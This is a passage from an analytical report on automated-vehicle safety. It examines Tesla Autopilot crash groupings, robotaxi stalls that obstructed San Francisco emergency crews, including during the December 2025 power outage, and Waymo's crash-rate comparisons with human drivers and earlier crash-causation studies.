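NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little information, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use. It divided the other 467 into three groups:

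| Group | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
| Tesla left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on wet pavement | 145 | 31% |
| Tesla left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 | 24% |

The 211 frontal crashes are evidence that partly automated cars hit things that are visible well in advance. In 59 crashes that NHTSA examined more closely, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. That description fits a parked fire truck better than a thin chain or a piece of debris.

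The groups do not separate vehicles from other obstacles, or common obstacles from rare ones. They also do not distinguish objects that Autopilot failed to detect from those it detected but did not brake for. NHTSA focused mainly on whether drivers were paying attention, and it concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping them engaged were too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. As in Tempe, the official explanation centers on the person who should have intervened and does not establish why the automation needed intervention.

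The sample probably also favors collisions with large objects. Tesla's remote data mostly covered crashes severe enough to set off airbags or seat-belt tensioners, which hitting a chain or a strip of tire seldom does. The 45% is therefore best read as the share of these fairly serious Autopilot crashes in which the car hit something avoidable. It can't be converted into a share for missed ordinary objects or applied to driverless taxis, which use different sensors and have no driver to fall back on.

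## Stalls and interference at emergency scenes

Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls concern cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. Robotaxis also make the opposite mistake of stopping in a traffic lane and staying there. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when they can't determine what to do. Stopping is usually safer than continuing in that situation, but a car waiting for assistance can block a bus, an ambulance or a fire station.

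### Why a car stops and stays stopped

The simplest reason for a stall is that the ADS has low confidence in its plan, so the car waits for a person to confirm it. At Waymo, "fleet response" agents respond to these confirmation requests, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

A car can also stall because its path is blocked. *Unusual Occurrence*, a set of San Francisco Fire Department incident reports from 2022 and 2023, describes a June 2023 case in which two parked fire vehicles left one lane open on Jackson Street. Two Cruise cars entered the lane from opposite ends, came nose to nose and stayed there until one backed up awkwardly.

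Other stops are fallback maneuvers, in which the ADS ends the trip and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. Cruise's cars were supposed to do this after a collision. In May 2023, a Cruise car was creeping toward a fire engine on Vermont Street, and a firefighter tried to stop it by moving a part mounted on the car's side, as the department had instructed. The car's screens then showed that it had "reported a collision", and it stayed next to the engine for several minutes.

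Remote help does not always end a stall. In June 2023, a Waymo car stalled facing a fire engine on a narrow street, and Waymo's support team could not back the car up remotely. While the fire crew was dealing with the car, a call came in about an unconscious patient, and the engine had to reverse out to respond.

A single stall can involve several of these problems. A car might stop because it can't classify a tarp, wait ten minutes for an agent, and then need a tow because the agent can't get the car moving. Better recognition would have prevented that stall, but a bystander who saw only a stopped car with its hazard lights on couldn't tell that.

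### Why crash data omits most stalls

A stalled car usually hits nothing, so there is no crash to report. Of 45 events in the fire department's reports, only two or three seem to meet the federal definition of a crash. In one, a Cruise car ran over hoses and fittings outside a fire station, and a chief estimated the damage at several thousand dollars. In another, a fire engine backed into a parked car while one of the firefighters guiding it was distracted by a Cruise car heading toward an officer. In the possible third, a Cruise car dragged an overhead wire, but the report does not mention damage.

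Stalls can also cause crashes where their role is hard to identify. SFMTA warned in *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, that a car stopped unexpectedly in a lane can lead to rear-end collisions and abrupt lane changes. NHTSA's published counts don't distinguish rear-end collisions with stalled cars from those with cars waiting at a red light.

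### San Francisco's record in 2022 and 2023

In late May 2022, San Francisco's emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. By the end of December, the city knew of 92 incidents. Most involved Cruise, which the commission had authorized to carry paying passengers in only 30 cars, at night.

Of the incidents SFMTA mapped, 88% were on streets with public transit and 19% were in intersections. In 15% of cases, several Cruise cars had stopped in a cluster. The stops lasted from minutes to hours. SFMTA did not sort the incidents by cause, so its data can't show how often a rare object was involved.

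Cruise argued that stopping was an appropriate and safe response. SFMTA replied that a stop does not demonstrate safe driving if the car's own behavior created the danger that the stop avoided. Both points are reasonable. A stop can be the safest choice at that moment and still be a failure, because a better system would not have needed to stop.

Waymo accounted for few of the early reports. In its *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), SFMTA noted that this could be because Waymo was driving fewer miles without a person on board. Later that year, SFMTA, SFCTA and the San Francisco Planning Department told the commission that the situation had changed.

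By August 2023, the total had reached almost 600. In *CPUC Status Conference*, a presentation by the city's fire, police and transportation officials, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) called this "likely a fraction" of the real number. Most people who pass a stationary car at night don't call 911. The companies had better figures but did not disclose them, and Cruise's answers to NHTSA about how often its staff had to retrieve cars were redacted in the public version.

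Members of Congress from the Bay Area also wanted the companies to release safety data. A Cruise spokesperson replied that the company followed its regulators' reporting requirements and reported more on-road data than is reported for most other vehicles, according to an article reproduced by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2023). Those requirements did not cover most stalls, so the reply did not address the main problem.

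Mission Local (2023) published 55 of the fire department's own reports on autonomous vehicles on August 8, two days before the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. The department first filed them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports, but in June it renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

According to the California State Assembly paper, within days of the vote Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet at the DMV's request. The paper does not explain how the fire truck collision happened, so we can't attribute it to perception, prediction or planning from that source alone.

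### What was unusual in the fire department's cases

The published set includes 47 reports filed between April 2022 and mid-July 2023. Two events were reported twice, so the reports cover 45 events. Of these, 27 involved Cruise, 17 involved Waymo and one involved an unnamed company. The table groups the events by what seems to have been most unusual for the car, though some could fit two rows.

| What was unusual | Events | Share | Example |
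|---|---|---|---|
| Hose, cones, caution tape or wire in the car's way | 6 | 13% | Cruise car runs over hoses outside a station |
| Emergency scene with parked fire vehicles or working crews | 15 | 33% | Cruise car sits behind a chief's vehicle for 20 minutes |
| Emergency vehicle met on the road | 15 | 33% | Waymo car blocks a rescue vehicle in a narrow street, delaying it by about 4 minutes |
| Fire vehicle leaving or backing into its station | 8 | 18% | Waymo car blocks a station door for over 8 minutes during a medical call |
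| Sleeping passenger in a stopped car | 1 | 2% | Waymo car blocks a narrow street |

The clearest case involving unrecognized objects happened during a windstorm on March 21, 2023. Fallen trees had pulled down overhead transit wires on Clay Street. The power was off, and firefighters had closed the block with caution tape and warning boards. Two Cruise cars went through the tape, caught a wire on their roofs, drove through a second line of tape, and stopped only after the wire tightened. Nothing in the firefighters' account suggests that either car reacted to the tape or the wire before hitting it.

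The other five object cases are less clear:

- In June 2022, a driverless car came to a complete stop in front of charged hoses, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph.
- In January 2023, a Cruise car stopped on top of a hose, between a fire engine and its crew.
- In April 2023, a Cruise car stopped at traffic cones around a training drill, then drove into the work area and through a jet of water.
- In May 2023, a Cruise car failed to stop for the hoses outside the station.
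- In June 2023, a Waymo car crept toward a charged hose. A firefighter put a wedge under its tire, but the car drove over the wedge, made a U-turn and left.

The cars that stopped at the hoses and the cones had presumably detected something. They may have misclassified it as safe to drive over, or a person may have told them to continue. When Nicholson and colleagues reviewed a sample of incidents with Cruise and Waymo, both companies cited errors by remote advisors. If an advisor missed the hose in a camera image, the recognition failure was partly human.

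An ADS could measure a fire hose's shape perfectly and still respond to it wrongly. A hose is a low ridge that a car can physically cross, much like a speed bump, but California law forbids driving over one that firefighters are using.

The share is 2 of 45, or 4%, counting only the Clay Street and May 2023 cases, where there is no sign that the cars reacted to the objects in time. Counting all six gives 13%. The broad share, which includes misclassified ordinary objects, could be much higher. When a Cruise car almost hit the back of a fire truck at an intersection, the firefighters could not have known whether it had misclassified the truck, detected it late, or expected it to clear the intersection sooner.

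The sample is also unusual because firefighters work among hoses and tape, so they see more of these objects than other people do. They would not normally file a report about a car that stalled for a plastic bag on an empty street. The record of their own encounters is also incomplete, since one officer commenting on an April 2023 report mentioned a belief that many more incidents were going unreported.

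The 47 reports do not include a well-known case from February 2023, when police officers tried to stop a Waymo car from rolling over a hose at a fire in the Sunset District. According to Mission Local, the car did not stop even after an officer lit a road flare. The officers eventually got it into park in the middle of an intersection.

In 2023, activists immobilized automated cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. That July, firefighters put one on a Cruise car after it had driven dangerously close to their truck. A cone on a hood is an ordinary object in a rare place, but it is unclear whether better recognition would help, because a car that correctly identified the cone might still have good reason not to drive away with it. In the July case, the cone was a response to the car's dangerous driving and did not cause it.

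### The December 2025 blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes.

Waymo attributes the trouble during the blackout to a backlog of requests from its cars rather than a recognition failure, although a photo caption in that article describes one car as "unable to detect traffic lights". According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car requests a "confirmation check" before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks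 out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

A backlog of requests for help can grow quickly. Suppose 20 agents each answer one request a minute. If cars send 10 requests a minute, almost none have to wait, but at 30 requests a minute the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Stalled cars also block the cars behind them, which may then need help too.

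Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets might have required moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo said that the location of these staff, some of whom work in the Philippines, had no effect on what happened.

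The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that lost its connection could not have received an answer, no matter how many agents were available. Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention connectivity, so it is unclear whether lost connections contributed.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". It is more accurate to call it a failure of both management and software, because the software needed more confirmations than the staff could provide.

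The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. The company said it did this as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. According to Lightsource, Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo and asked it to remove the cars immediately.

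The company has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline dispatchers further and begun to triage operational problems. None of these changes involves recognizing a new kind of object. The company would not disclose how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity.

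### How many cars stalled, and how many needed retrieving

Waymo initially withheld the number of cars that stalled during San Francisco's December power outage, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January. At a March hearing, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA and KQED instead refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, because 1,500 different cars would have been half of Waymo's national fleet, and one car could stop at several dark intersections and be counted each time.

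Accounts of what happened to the cars afterwards seem to conflict:

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| Waymo, quoted by Fortune in December 2025 | Most active trips ended before the cars returned to depots or pulled over |
| SFCTA, on the March 2026 hearing | At least 63 manual retrievals, with first responders handling at least two |
| Waymo, quoted by KQED in March 2026 | 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cars moved by first responders |
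| California State Assembly, June 2026 | The cars completed their trips and returned to their depot |

The statements from Waymo and SFCTA are mostly consistent. Either 62 or 64 cars needed someone to move them, depending on whether Waymo's 62 includes the two that first responders moved. Most of the others apparently drove away once they received an answer or an instruction to park. The Assembly paper is therefore right about most of the cars but wrong if it refers to all of them.

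About 4% of the stoppages ended in a retrieval. California's new immobilization reporting rules cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive. If those rules had applied in December 2025, about 60 events would have qualified, and more than 1,500 stops of two minutes or longer would probably have gone unreported. The car that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes would have counted only if a person eventually had to move it.

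### The share of stalls involving rare objects

The blackout was an infrastructure failure. Traffic lights are ordinary objects, and the cars had a rule for dark ones, so the blackout belongs with unusual road situations. Arguably, though, some confirmation checks would have been unnecessary if the cars had identified dark signals more reliably.

Infrastructure failures add disproportionately to any count of stalls because an outage can stop hundreds of cars, while a chain or a hose usually stops one or two. In one weekend, Waymo logged more than twice as many stoppages as the public reports San Francisco had collected for both companies by August 2023, although those reports certainly missed many stops. Cruise had a similar problem in 2022, when two fleetwide outages stopped its cars on public roads, according to WIRED reporting summarized by The Broodle.

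The share of events involving hoses, cones, tape and wire depends on how the blackout is counted. If it is added to the fire department's 45 events as one event, the six such cases are still 13% of the total. If each of the nearly 1,600 stoppages counts separately and none involved a rare object, the share falls to about 0.4%. Neither figure is a good estimate for stalls in general, because the fire department recorded only interference with its own work and the blackout was exceptional.

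Rare objects appeared in a minority of the fire department's recorded cases, while most involved fire vehicles, crews and narrow streets. In 2023, Nicholson and colleagues asked on the city's behalf for better perception of tape, cones and wires, but also for quicker exclusion zones around emergencies and faster communication with the companies.

California has since adopted the last two. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules requiring companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. An exclusion zone works whether or not a car can recognize a hose. It could also make recognition failures look rarer than they are, since fewer cars would get close enough to fail.

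There is less evidence from other cities. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting, according to KQED, which does not say why the car blocked it.

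## Crash types in developers' safety studies

The safety studies that developers publish count crashes per mile, so they leave out stalled taxis that nothing hits. Unlike the records of stalls, they include how far the cars drove. The most detailed studies also sort crashes by type, and collisions with poles, gates and fallen cargo should mostly appear under "single vehicle".

### Building a human benchmark

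A crash rate for automated cars means little without a human rate to compare it with. Waymo (2023) described the company's first million driverless miles and proposed comparing only the events that human drivers would typically report. Two of its collisions met that standard. Waymo also wanted the comparison to account for road types, traffic, weather and time of day.

The method on Waymo's safety data page has four steps:

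1. Count the crashes of its driverless cars at a given level of severity, using the reports it files under the Standing General Order.
2. Collect police-reported crashes and miles driven for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. Weight the human crash rates by where Waymo's cars drive, since dense parts of a city usually have more crashes per mile.
4. Raise the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

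The main severity levels are any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. The correction in step 4 applies only to the first. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so every 68 reported injury crashes represent 100 actual ones.

Both rates count vehicles in crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars therefore adds two to the human total, which is fair because Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its driving may have contributed, because police data omits vehicles that made no contact.

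The human-driver benchmark for injury crashes is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Waymo drove 30% of its 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026 in San Francisco, but human drivers covering the same miles would be expected to have 56% of their injury crashes there. Weighted by Waymo's mileage in the five cities, the benchmark is 3.91 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.71, which is 82% lower.

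### Injury crashes by type

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into eleven groups. According to Jang, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction from the human benchmark, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were also significantly less common.

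Waymo (2025) added outcomes by crash type to its downloadable data that September. The newer figures through March 2026 cover almost four times the mileage of the study:

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, between vehicles | 340 | 13 | 0.059 | 96% | 93% to 98% |
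| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | 0.331 | 48% | 34% to 59% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 0.027 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | 0.009 | 97% | 88% to more than 99% |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 57 | 11 | 0.050 | 81% | 65% to 90% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | 0.041 | 84% | 70% to 93% |
| Secondary crash | 46 | 19 | 0.086 | 59% | 36% to 75% |
| Motorcycle | 38 | 6 | 0.027 | 84% | 66% to 94% |
| All others | 17 | 3 | 0.014 | 83% | 48% to 96% |

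These groups contain 142 of Waymo's roughly 156 injury crashes. The rates and intervals are calculated from Waymo's published counts. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are slightly too narrow.

Waymo improved least on human drivers in front-to-rear crashes, which make up about 47% of its injury crashes but 16% of those expected of human drivers. The table does not show which vehicle hit the other, though in the federal data the automated car is usually the one hit from behind.

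Waymo's September 2026 update extended the total to 271 million miles. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo claimed 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, the same 82% reduction as before. The reduction in serious crashes was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), compared with 94% through March.

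### Two single-vehicle injuries and no airbags

Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes, or one per 110 million miles, compared with one per 3.7 million miles for the human benchmark. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 31 million miles to one per 900 million. Even the highest rate in that range is about one-eighth of the benchmark rate.

Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, while human drivers would be expected to have 45 over the same distance. The lower end of the 95% interval is a 92% reduction.

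The number of single-vehicle injury crashes has also stopped rising, at least for now. An earlier version of the page, from March 2026, already listed two for Waymo, against 46 expected. Those figures probably run through December 2025, when Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing. If so, Waymo drove another 50 million miles without a third such crash.

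Single-vehicle crashes make up 1.3% of Waymo's injury crashes (interval 0.2% to 4.6%), compared with 7% for the human benchmark. They make up none of Waymo's 66 crashes with an airbag deployment (interval up to 5.4%), compared with 12% for the benchmark. These shares agree fairly well with results from Jang's method, which needs no mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types. If the rate of one crash type falls by a larger proportion than the total rate, its share of crashes falls too.

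Waymo's chart does not show what its cars hit in the two injury crashes, but Waymo publishes the federal report numbers behind each outcome, so a researcher could look up the narratives. The objects were not necessarily rare. Waymo notes that police data treats a parked car as a fixed object, so hitting one could count as a single-vehicle crash.

A driverless taxi can also hit a pole with no one inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Waymo carried passengers for only about 53% of its recent miles in California. If that proportion held for all its driverless miles, a fairer benchmark might be about 32 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 60. Waymo had two, which would still be 94% fewer.

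The correction for unreported crashes makes even less difference. Without it, the 60 expected crashes would become 41, and the reduction would be 95%.

### Criticism of the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes, which is an obvious reason to question its results. The company responds that federal rules require it to report every crash involving an injury or an airbag deployment, that NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports, and that its method has passed peer review. Outsiders have also reached similar results, which is a stronger reason to trust Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues identified 64 likely police-reportable crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

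Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent. The mileage data came from Waymo, so the study is not wholly independent.

The 85% reduction is smaller than the 97% on Waymo's page. This may be because IIHS included crashes without injuries. If automated cars hit objects mostly at low speed, including milder crashes should shrink their advantage in single-vehicle crashes. Chance could also explain the gap, since only two of the study's likely police-reportable crashes were with fixed objects.

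Differences in the roads driven also make the comparison less certain. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by location should correct for part of this difference, because slow residential areas have their own human crash rates, but it cannot fully match Waymo's cars to human drivers on the same street.

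Jacobs also reports that Waymo had a higher share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did, which is surprising because lidar does not need daylight. Waymo's cars may perceive less well at night, or they may do more of their driving then than human drivers do. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are higher late at night and that it cannot adjust for this, because its human mileage data consists of yearly averages. If its cars do drive more at night, the missing adjustment makes them look less safe than they are.

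A third criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the crashes that happen today, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers. It has compared its cars' collision avoidance with that of a hypothetical unimpaired driver who is always watching the hazard, but that comparison doesn't produce a crash rate.

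Waymo's reply is reasonable for overall safety. The choice of benchmark matters more for single-vehicle crashes, because sober, alert drivers seldom run off the road. The 97% figure could be much smaller if measured against such drivers.

Critics have also asked whether Waymo has driven enough miles. Waymo responds that statistical confidence depends on the number of crashes and the size of the difference. Its example is 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, which was already 71% below the benchmark and well outside the range of chance. The argument also works for single-vehicle crashes, where Waymo had zero against the benchmark's 45, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It would not work for a type of crash that human drivers rarely have, such as hitting a chain across a driveway.

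### Other developers and insurance claims

Waymo is the only company for which anyone can do this analysis with much confidence. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that IIHS found 50 likely police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate meaningful crash rates for them because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage.

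An older study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco using mileage that both had reported to California's regulators. It covers about one million driverless miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise, along with human ride-hail drivers and automated cars with a safety driver. Its crash types are less useful for finding object strikes, and they differ from Waymo's. Collisions with pedestrians have their own class, while those with cyclists and scooters count as multi-vehicle collisions.

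The mileage is also far too small to compare how well Cruise and human drivers avoid objects. At the benchmark rate on Waymo's page, human drivers would have about 0.2 single-vehicle injury crashes in 750,000 miles, so Cruise could have been several times worse and still had no such crashes.

Insurers' liability claims reflect responsibility for crashes more closely than the federal crash data do. When another driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind, the robotaxi's owner does not usually have to pay, so liability claims exclude many of the crashes in the federal data. Researchers first compared Waymo's third-party claims over 3.8 million miles with those of human drivers, matching them by zip code. Waymo describes a later study as a collaboration with the insurer Swiss Re.

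That study covers 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin:

| Human benchmark | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the newest vehicles, with modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarizes these figures, which do not distinguish types of crash but do include some object strikes that the injury and airbag counts miss. For example, if a robotaxi breaks a parking gate, the gate's owner can claim for the damage even though nobody was hurt. The rate of all property damage claims was 12% of the rate for human drivers.

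A claim requires a loss. Running over a strip of tire damages only the robotaxi, so it would not lead to a third-party claim. If a chain came loose from its hook, its owner might not bother to file a claim.

### Waymo's list of contacts from 2019 and 2020

None of these studies describes individual crashes, though Waymo once published such descriptions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes every contact that the company's cars had in part of the Phoenix area during 6.1 million miles with a test driver in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020. It includes even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car.

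Waymo counted simulated contacts as well as actual ones. Whenever a test driver took over, Waymo ran its software on the car's recorded sensor data to simulate what the car would have done next. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo modeled how that person would have reacted, because a driver who had no reason to brake in reality might have braked for the simulated car. In total, there were 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

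The last column below is an interpretation, since Schwall and colleagues do not trace the contacts to stages of the ADS.

| What happened | Actual | Simulated | Possible ADS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 14 | 1 | Unnecessary braking in the simulated case |
| Waymo car hit a vehicle that cut in and braked hard | 0 | 1 | Unlikely |
| Another driver failed to yield to the Waymo car | 1 | 10 | Late prediction in some cases |
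| Waymo car turned right into a vehicle passing on its right | 0 | 4 | Prediction, planning or a missed vehicle |
| Another vehicle changed lanes into the Waymo car | 1 | 7 | Unlikely |
| Waymo car moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane | 0 | 2 | Prediction or planning |
| Pedestrian or cyclist ran into the stopped Waymo car | 1 | 2 | An unexpected stop |
| Another vehicle reversed into the Waymo car | 1 | 1 | Unlikely |
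| Wrong-way driver hit the Waymo car head-on | 0 | 1 | Unlikely |

The best candidates for ADS errors are the four right turns, the two sideways movements and the simulated rear-end crash, in which the Waymo car braked almost to a stop during a left turn. These seven make up 15% of the 47, and all involve ordinary vehicles. In most of them, the Waymo car seems to have misjudged what another driver would do. One of the sideways movements was in front of a vehicle traveling more than 30 mph over the speed limit, which would be hard for anyone to predict.

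All seven also come from simulation. In the 18 actual contacts, the Waymo car never drove into anyone. Because test drivers intervened, a table of the same cars' actual crashes would have left out all the likely errors.

In two of the simulated crashes with drivers who failed to yield, the other vehicle was hidden at first, so better recognition could not have helped until it appeared. In another, the software predicted that a tractor-trailer would run a stop sign and braked from 44 to 31 mph before impact. Perception and prediction both seem to have worked in that crash, though perhaps not early enough.

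None of the 47 contacts was with a fixed object, and no Waymo car left the road or rolled over. Crashes of these kinds make up 20% of police-reported human crashes on urban roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and 27% of fatal ones. If the 47 are a fair sample, the true share of contacts with fixed objects could still be as high as 7.5%.

The simulated count of zero is weaker evidence than the actual count, because a simulation can miss a collision with an object that the car never detected. Schwall and colleagues say they searched for contacts by comparing the car's position with those of other "agents", such as drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, which would not include a chain. Waymo's severity scale does mention static objects, so the company presumably had some way of checking for them. Replaying the original sensor data also gave the software another chance to detect an object it had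 missed.

Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of disengagements would not have led to any contact. In simulation, 27 disengagements did lead to contact, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in total if that percentage applies to these miles. Nobody outside the company could check the simulations of the rest.

Waymo's later record suggests that the count of zero was partly due to luck, or to the suburban roads in that part of Phoenix. The company's recall over chains and gates covers 16 collisions, and it had driven roughly 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. At that rate, 6.1 million miles would produce about two such collisions, with about a 14% chance of none.

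### Why few single-vehicle crashes need not mean few recognition failures

Waymo's cars have very few serious single-vehicle crashes, but comparing them with human drivers is a poor test of how often they fail to recognize rare objects. Human single-vehicle crashes often begin with a driver who is drunk, asleep or going too fast, and an ADS avoids most of these without being especially good at recognizing objects.

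A large reduction in injury crashes could occur without any improvement in recognizing unusual objects. Suppose that 58 of the 60 expected injury crashes happen because drivers lose control or drift off the road, and two because they fail to notice an unusual object. An ADS that never loses control or drifts, but notices unusual objects no better than a human, would have two crashes, which is the same number Waymo had and a 97% reduction. The true split in Waymo's cities is unknown.

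Most collisions with rare objects are also too gentle to count in the injury and airbag figures. Schwall and colleagues expected front airbags to deploy when an impact changes a car's speed by about 10 mph or more. A car that hit an immovable gate at 8 mph and stopped would lose only 8 mph, which is below that threshold. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its federally reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Those crashes could easily include a light brush with a chain. The 16 collisions in the recall evidently had almost no effect on the injury and airbag figures.

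Some recognition failures would appear under other crash types. If mistaken braking by the Waymo car caused just 5% of the 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, that would be about four crashes, twice the number of single-vehicle injury crashes. A swerve around fallen cargo could end in a lateral collision.

Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, in cities that Waymo has mapped in detail and where it rarely snows. A ladder in the road is easier to stop for at 25 mph than at 65, and drivers are more likely to meet fallen cargo at high speed on a freeway. A low crash rate on city streets is therefore weak evidence of how often the same software would hit debris on freeways.

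Finally, crash rates don't count failures without an impact, such as stalls and most drives into closed lanes, but they do include the miles driven on those trips. If Waymo had included freeways in its crash rates, trips where its cars entered construction zones without hitting anything would have made the cars look safer.

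## Causes of human crashes as a baseline

The human benchmarks in developers' safety studies measure how often people crash, but not why. NHTSA has funded several large studies of causes since the 1970s. In each, the most common kind of driver error was failing to notice something in time. Drivers usually missed something ordinary, such as a car approaching an intersection or traffic stopped ahead.

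### How the main studies assign causes

The oldest of these studies, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979), covered one county in Indiana. Technicians went to the scenes of 2,258 crashes soon after they happened. A second team, which included a human-factors specialist, an automotive engineer and a crash reconstruction specialist, examined 420 of the crashes in more depth. This team calculated speeds and paths, inspected the vehicles, and interviewed and tested the drivers.

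The team counted a factor as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. Measuring the share of failures caused by rare objects requires the same test. A "certain" cause meant roughly 95% confidence and a "probable" cause roughly 80%. Human factors were at least probable causes in 92.6% of the 420 crashes, environmental factors in 33.8% and vehicle factors in 12.6%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one crash could have several causes.

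The next study analyzed 1,183 crash reports. According to Khan and colleagues, the reports came from two national databases for 1991 to 1993, and the analysts weighted them by severity to better match the national mix of crashes. The primary cause was a recognition error in 44% of the crashes, a decision error in 23%, and an erratic action, such as losing control of the vehicle, in 8%. It was alcohol, drowsiness or illness in 14%, slippery roads in 8%, and vehicle defects in about 3%.

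The largest study began in 2005, when NHTSA sent researchers to crash scenes across the country. They listened to police and ambulance radio to arrive before the police cleared the road. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) uses 5,471 of these crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes. For each one, the researchers recorded a critical event, which made the crash imminent, and normally one critical reason, the immediate reason for that event.

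| Study | Crashes | Recognition errors | Decision errors | Causes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, in-depth team, probable causes | 420 | 56% | 52% | Any number |
| Crash reports from 1991–1993 | 1,183 | 44% | 23% | One primary cause |
| National survey, 2005–2007 | 5,471 | 38% | 32% | Usually one critical reason |

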